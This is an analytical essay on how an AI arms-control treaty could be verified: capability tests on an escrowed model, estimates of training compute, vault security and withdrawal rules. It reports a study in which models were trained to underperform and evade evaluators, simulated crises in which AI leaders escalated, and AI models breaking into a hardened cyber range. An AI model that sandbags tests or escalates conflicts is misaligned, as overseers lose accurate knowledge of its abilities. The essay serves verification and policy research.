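Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could measure neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of how it will behave. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of networks in terms people can understand, but their findings aren't yet widely accepted.

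Examiners therefore have to ask the model to do something and see whether it can. Ordinary questions are not enough, because M may refuse, misunderstand the format or need practice. A fair test would include fine-tuning:

1. The two states agree on the task, the scoring and the pass mark before the opening.
2. The examiners test M with careful instructions and any tools the treaty allows.
3. They fine-tune a temporary copy on correct examples of similar tasks.
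4. They test this copy on tasks that weren't among the examples.
5. They give the same fine-tuning to a model that both states accept as harmless, to see how much of the ability came from the examples themselves.

Fine-tuning M on 10 million tokens would take only about 6 x 10^19 operations, or roughly a minute of calculation on the 1,000 chips in the examination room.

If M performs the forbidden task in a properly controlled test, it has the ability. A poor result doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, since better instructions, tools or examples might bring it out. If M succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts on average, it would fail all of the first 300 about 74 percent of the time, yet a user who could try thousands of times and recognize a correct answer would eventually get one.

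A model may also perform below its real ability when tested. In a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Fine-tuning consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an improvement wasn't proof of concealment. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation may be too immature to verify many important properties, even with the right model in a secure facility.

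The same difficulty applies to behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Help Net Security describes a study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly and in hard-to-predict ways. Examiners can test M in many situations without encountering one that triggers the behavior. Their report should therefore list the tests M passed and not claim that M is safe in general.

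### Whether its training exceeded the cap

For a dense model, the usual estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 x parameters x training tokens

When a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six. M has 10^12 parameters, so:

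Declared run: 5 x 10^25 / (6 x 10^12) = 8.3 trillion tokens

Run at the cap: 10^26 / (6 x 10^12) = 16.7 trillion tokens

The examiners can confirm the number of parameters, but they can't read the number of tokens from the finished weights.

They could try to infer it from how well M performs. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that predicts a model's average error from its parameters and training tokens. For a trillion parameters, the predicted error is 1.823 after 8.3 trillion tokens and 1.805 after 16.7 trillion. Doubling the training lowers the predicted error by only about 1 percent, and a later correction to the formula roughly halves that difference. Better data or better algorithms could easily have the same effect. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that algorithmic improvements had been halving the compute needed for a given performance about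 every eight months.

M's size is also a clue. A rule of thumb from Hoffmann's paper is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of compute. By that rule, a budget of 5 x 10^25 operations suits a model with about 650 billion parameters. A trillion parameters would suit a run of 1.2 x 10^26, which is above the cap. State B would reasonably find this suspicious, but State A might have run short of good data or stopped the training early. M's size is therefore a reason to look at the records, not a substitute for them.

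The sealed data and code give the number of tokens and the operations per token. Repeating segments of the training run tests whether the training transcript is accurate, and the chip logs show whether the machines did work that the transcript leaves out.

*Hawkeye* (2026) notes that when an auditor repeats even an honest training run, small numerical differences can accumulate and produce different weights. The examiners should therefore repeat one segment several times on each type of chip involved, to measure normal variation before they decide what counts as a failure.

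### Where the formula breaks down

The simple formula can be badly wrong for modern training methods. The following examples all involve models with 1 trillion parameters.

| Training | Estimate from the formula | Actual operations |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens, with the chips recalculating some results to save memory | 9 x 10^25 | 1.2 x 10^26 |
| A sparse model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, trained on 8.3 trillion tokens | 5 x 10^25 | 2.5 x 10^24 |
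| M's declared run, plus reinforcement learning on 2 trillion tokens | 6.2 x 10^25 | 1.02 x 10^26 |
| M's declared run, on text written by a teacher with 5 trillion parameters | 5 x 10^25 | 1.33 x 10^26, plus the teacher's own training |

**Recalculation.** To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. This can raise the number of operations per weight and token from six to eight. The run in the table is legal if the treaty counts only the operations in the formula, but illegal if it counts every operation the chips perform.

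For sparse models, the formula should use the number of parameters active for each token rather than the total. If examiners mistook the sparse model for a dense one, they would overestimate its compute by a factor of 20.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, so it first has to generate its attempts, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. If it writes ten equally long answers to every question and trains on the best one, each token it keeps requires 10 x 2 + 6 = 26 operations per weight, instead of the six needed for training alone. The discarded attempts don't appear in the final training data, so the treaty should require State A to record them.

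**Distillation.** The teacher in the table would need 8.3 x 10^25 operations just to generate the student's 8.3 trillion training tokens. None of this computation is visible in the student's parameter count. The treaty has to specify whether it counts toward the student's total and, if so, how to divide it among several students of the same teacher.

State A and State B should settle these definitions before the examination. Afterward, each would know which definition favored its side.

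### What would settle the case of M

Suppose the logs opened earlier in the dispute show that M's 16,000 chips spent 11 weeks on training. At the speed used for M throughout, they performed about 1.06 x 10^26 operations, 6 percent above the cap. M broke the cap only if nearly all of those operations went into training M. State A says that the first 5 x 10^25 went into the declared run and the rest into a separate model.

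The examiners can check this explanation by asking State A to produce the second model and running a lineage test. If the two models are unrelated, the M segments repeat correctly, and the second model's records account for the other 5.6 x 10^25 operations, the examiners should clear State A. If the second model is a continuation of M, its total is 1.06 x 10^26 operations, which breaks the cap if the treaty counts further training. The lineage test can't distinguish a continuation from a model that shared M's random start, so the examiners would also need the second model's first checkpoint.

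A segment that falls well outside normal variation shows that something is wrong with the records, but not how many operations State A used. The treaty should make deliberately false records a violation in themselves, so that State B doesn't have to prove the exact total. State A should still have a chance to correct an honest mistake.

The examination will be inconclusive if the sample passes and State A can't account for the other six weeks. Under the treaty, the outcome should then depend on whether State A had a duty to keep the missing records. If it did, it has broken the record-keeping rule and should face the penalty for that. If it didn't, which is likely for a model trained before the escrow existed, the examiners should report that they couldn't decide. State B's remedy should be closer monitoring of M's successor.

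### Models that nobody deposited

None of these tests can find a model that State A never declared. A lineage test compares two models, and State B can't provide a copy of one it has never seen. If State A distilled M from an undeclared model, the deposit might contain text that no declared model had written, but State A could claim that the text came from people or from a public model.

Using a secret model may still expose it. If State B obtained enough of the model's answers, it could compare them with those of every declared model. Finding no match would be a lead but not proof, because further training can disguise a declared model. *One Token Is Enough* gives the example of a model that Nvidia derived from Llama but whose answers now look more like Qwen's.

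The main defense is to account for the chips. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centers, partly because relatively few companies make them. They warn that developers could combine several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large training run. Harack and colleagues plan on the assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centers too.

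Small gaps in the accounts matter when a country has many chips. Suppose State A owns the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, and inspectors can account for 95 percent of the chips' time. The remaining 5 percent equals 25,000 chips working continuously, which could perform 10^26 operations in 46 days. If inspectors could account for 99 percent, the same run would take 231 days, leaving much more time for an engineer to report it or a power company to notice the demand.

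## Protecting the store and planning for withdrawal

After an examination, the custodian still has to keep M safe for the next dispute. By then the vault may also hold other models, because a working treaty would lead both states to deposit several, along with the code and records that show how to build them.

A vault holding many models would be a more valuable target than any one developer. Suppose each model is worth $1 billion to a thief who has a 20 percent chance of success. The thief could justify spending up to $200 million to steal one model, but up to $2 billion to rob a vault of ten if one break-in yielded them all. Each model should therefore have its own key, and the key holders should keep shares of different models' keys on separate devices. An intruder who only wanted to destroy evidence wouldn't need a key. State A, for example, could do this if it had cheated.

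The vault is in one respect easier to defend than a developer's systems, because it can stay disconnected from the internet until a trigger occurs, while a developer has to keep its models connected to serve customers.

### What a leading state could do

RAND, a US research organization, interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and defined five security levels based on the attackers each level should stop.

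| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guarded data centers and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Four layers, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
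| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers, and storage on a completely isolated network |

If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of beating each security layer, and the layers were independent, two layers would stop 75 percent of attacks, four would stop 94 percent and eight would stop 99.6 percent. These figures would be far too optimistic if one corrupt official had access to several layers. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover.

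M's vault needs SL5, because stealing a rival's best model would be a top priority for any intelligence service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for keeping weights in an isolated enclosure with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobits per second, copying M's 2 terabytes would take about five years. The limit wouldn't protect M's key, which is small enough to leave in about three thousandths of a second.

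Developers are far from this standard. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, a summary of a December 2026 Financial Times article, puts both companies at or just below SL3. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places leading developers at roughly SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching even that level, which RAND expects an organization to put in place over six to 12 months.

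In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, but doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the field's ten most important projects. The module still has to be designed and built. Several members of the team disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

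Much of the unfinished work concerns protecting a model while it runs. A vault of encrypted drives doesn't run the model, so the two states could seal M before anyone has built an examination room that meets SL5. But escrow conflicts with one SL5 requirement no matter when the model is sealed, because RAND's benchmark prohibits any system for retrieving keys or getting access by another route, and the purpose of an escrow is to provide such a system.

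The developer's own copy of M probably remains easier to steal than the sealed copy. If the developer's copy had a 10 percent chance of being stolen each year and the sealed copy had a 1 percent chance, the combined risk would be 10.9 percent. If the developer improved its security, the sealed copy would account for a larger share of the risk.

### What AI adds to the attack

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on an exercise in which models attacked a well-defended simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra gained the administrative control they sought in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

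These results overstate the danger to a well-guarded site. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

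At least one attack on a real developer has also succeeded. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting program.

An AI model cannot reach an unplugged drive over the internet, but it can attack the custodian's email, the key holders' offices and the companies that maintain the locks. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. The device that signs the council's opening certificates should therefore also stay offline, because a thief who could forge a certificate might persuade honest key holders to release their shares.

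### Protective choices and their costs

| Choice | What it prevents | Main cost | Effect on an opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline storage | Attacks over a network | Staff move and test drives by hand | Adds days, and old drives may fail |
| Encrypted files and key shares in different countries | One host obtaining a readable model | Agreements with many governments | Adds travel and coordination |
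| Several partial stores | Loss or theft of everything at one site | More hosts and guards | More reliable, but slower to assemble |
| Joint seals and guards | Secret entry | Permanent teams from both states | Either state could stall by withdrawing its guards |
| Destruction on intrusion | Capture of readable files or keys | False alarms and sabotage | Could make an opening impossible |

**Offline storage.** Keeping the records offline may delay access by a few days, which hardly matters in a procedure that takes nearly five months. Drive failure is a bigger concern. The records for 20 training segments fill 120 drives of 2 terabytes each. If each drive has a 2 percent chance of failing in storage, the chance that all 120 will work is only 9 percent. A second copy of each drive raises the chance of recovering everything to 95 percent, and a third raises it above 99.9 percent. The custodian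 can find bad drives early, without the decryption key, by hashing the encrypted files every year and comparing the results with the published commitments.

**Partial stores.** The custodian could divide each encrypted file into five coded pieces, any three of which could rebuild it. Each piece is a third of the original size, so five take up less space than two full copies. At the 5 percent failure rate assumed earlier for each host, the custodian could not rebuild the file 0.12 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for two full copies. A saboteur would also have to destroy three sites instead of two. But the treaty would need three more host states, and for M that is probably too much negotiation for a small gain.

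Seals and guards make secret entry difficult, but they can't stop a determined government. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. Other countries knew immediately, but North Korea still got the plutonium. For M, the treaty should also prevent either state from blocking an opening by withholding its guards. If a state's team doesn't appear within 48 hours of a scheduled opening, the others should proceed and record its absence.

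**Destruction on intrusion.** Scher and Thiergart describe enclosures that destroy a chip when they detect tampering. These would suit the examination room, where the weights are briefly readable, and the devices that hold key shares, since M remains recoverable if two of the five shares are lost. They would suit the encrypted drives poorly. If each site had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm every year, it would have an 18 percent chance of destroying its files within ten years. State A could also set off the alarm deliberately. The vault's alarms should lock the doors and alert both states, but leave the encrypted files intact.

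### If the host seizes the site

Even a friendly host country can suddenly become unreliable. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base, where the United States stored an estimated 50 nuclear bombs. They then arrested the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of supporting the plotters. The bombs stayed under American guard, and coded locks would have made them hard for anyone else to use.

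Encryption gives M similar protection, but the host could keep the drives and wait for a chance to steal the key. The key holders could prevent this by erasing their shares. If at least three of the five actually erased theirs, nobody could rebuild the key. But if both storage sites used the same key, this would also make the surviving copy useless.

The trusted cluster should therefore encrypt M twice at the original sealing, with a different key for each site. If one host seized its drives, the holders could erase their shares of that site's key and keep the others. Each holder would only have to store a second 32-byte share. The two keys have to be in place before a seizure, because nobody can change the key on drives that a hostile government already has.

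A seizure during an examination would be much worse. The guards would have only minutes to cut the power and destroy the machines' memory, and a host planning a seizure would probably wait for an examination. The second host state should have its own examination room so that the two states can move an opening there if relations with the first host deteriorate.

### How much notice to require

Most arms control treaties let a party leave when it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

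| Notice | Treaties |
|---|---|
| About three months | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, New START |
| Six months | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Open Skies Treaty, test-ban treaty |
| Twelve months | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and longer if the departing state is at war |

Three months would be too short for M. Suppose State A announces its withdrawal on the day State B makes its accusation. Under the procedure described earlier, the logs could be opened on day 54, the sample of training records on day 98 and the final weights on day 142. State A would leave the treaty on day 90, eight days before anyone could examine the sample. Six months would cover the votes and waiting periods but leave little time for examinations or an appeal. Twelve months would be enough time for all of these.

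The notice period also needs clear rules. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. The other parties never agreed whether its withdrawal was valid. Under M's treaty, a state that suspends its notice should have to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

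A long notice period doesn't help if State B finds its evidence in the last week. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty deals with this by preserving duties that arose while a state was still a member. Burundi's withdrawal took effect on October 27, 2017, two days after the court's judges authorized an investigation there. The investigation continued, but the court had no police to arrest anyone in Burundi. M's custodian would be in a stronger position because the files and key shares are already outside State A.

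### Return, destruction or continued sealing

| After State A leaves | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian returns the drives | State A gets a clean break | Nobody can prove that no other copy remains |
| The custodian destroys the drives and the holders erase the key | Later theft becomes much less likely | State A can get rid of the evidence by withdrawing |
| The deposit stays sealed | State B can still investigate past violations | State A's model remains in foreign hands |

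State A already has M, so getting the drives back gives it only some protection against theft. Destroying them gives it the same protection more cheaply. Either choice rewards a state that leaves to avoid being caught.

Continued sealing is the best rule for M, as long as it has an end date. The deposit should stay sealed for two years after State A's withdrawal takes effect. During that time, State B could ask to open it only to examine M's training before the withdrawal. After the two years, the holders would erase their shares unless a request was still pending. The same rule should apply to State B's models. Otherwise, State B could examine M, withdraw the next day and take its own models out of reach.

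None of these rules can undo an opening, since State B could return every official drive and still keep a secret copy. The custodian should record which files the examiners have decrypted, so that State A knows which ones may have leaked. Lineage tests might later identify a stolen copy, but State A would first need access to the suspected model.

### How a sealed model loses value

Leading models don't stay ahead for long. In July 2026 AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. The gap was about seven months in longer simulated attacks, though AISI considers that result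 weaker because it used fewer scenarios.

If M was a leading model when State A sealed it, free models might therefore match it at such tasks before State B made its accusation a year later. A thief would then have much less reason to steal M. But the gap may differ in other fields, and AISI measured it without a treaty in force. A compute cap or a ban on releasing weights could keep M among the leading models for longer.

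The cost of replacing M gives another estimate. If the computation needed to match M halves every eight months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, a developer could match it after two years with an eighth of the computation, or 2,000 H100s for five weeks instead of 16,000. If M's value to a thief falls at the same rate and the annual risk of theft is small and constant, the total expected loss from keeping M sealed forever equals the loss from keeping it at full value for:

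8 months / ln 2 = 8 / 0.693 = 11.5 months

Seven eighths of that loss falls in the first two years, so keeping the deposit for ten years is only slightly riskier than keeping it for two. The deposit would also still be available if an engineer came forward in the eighth year.

Some of the deposit would stay sensitive for longer. If State A's armed forces still use M, or a model built from it, an enemy could study the stolen weights to find inputs that make the system fail. M's military value would then last until State A retired those systems. The code may also contain methods that competitors haven't discovered. According to a separate RAND report, such knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people. Medical records in the training data could remain sensitive for the patients' lifetimes.

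Ten years from the sealing is a reasonable limit for M if neither state withdraws. State A should be able to ask for personal records to be removed earlier if they aren't needed for a pending request. After the first two years, the council could lower the number of votes required to open the final weights from nine to eight, unless State A shows the judges that its armed forces still depend on M.
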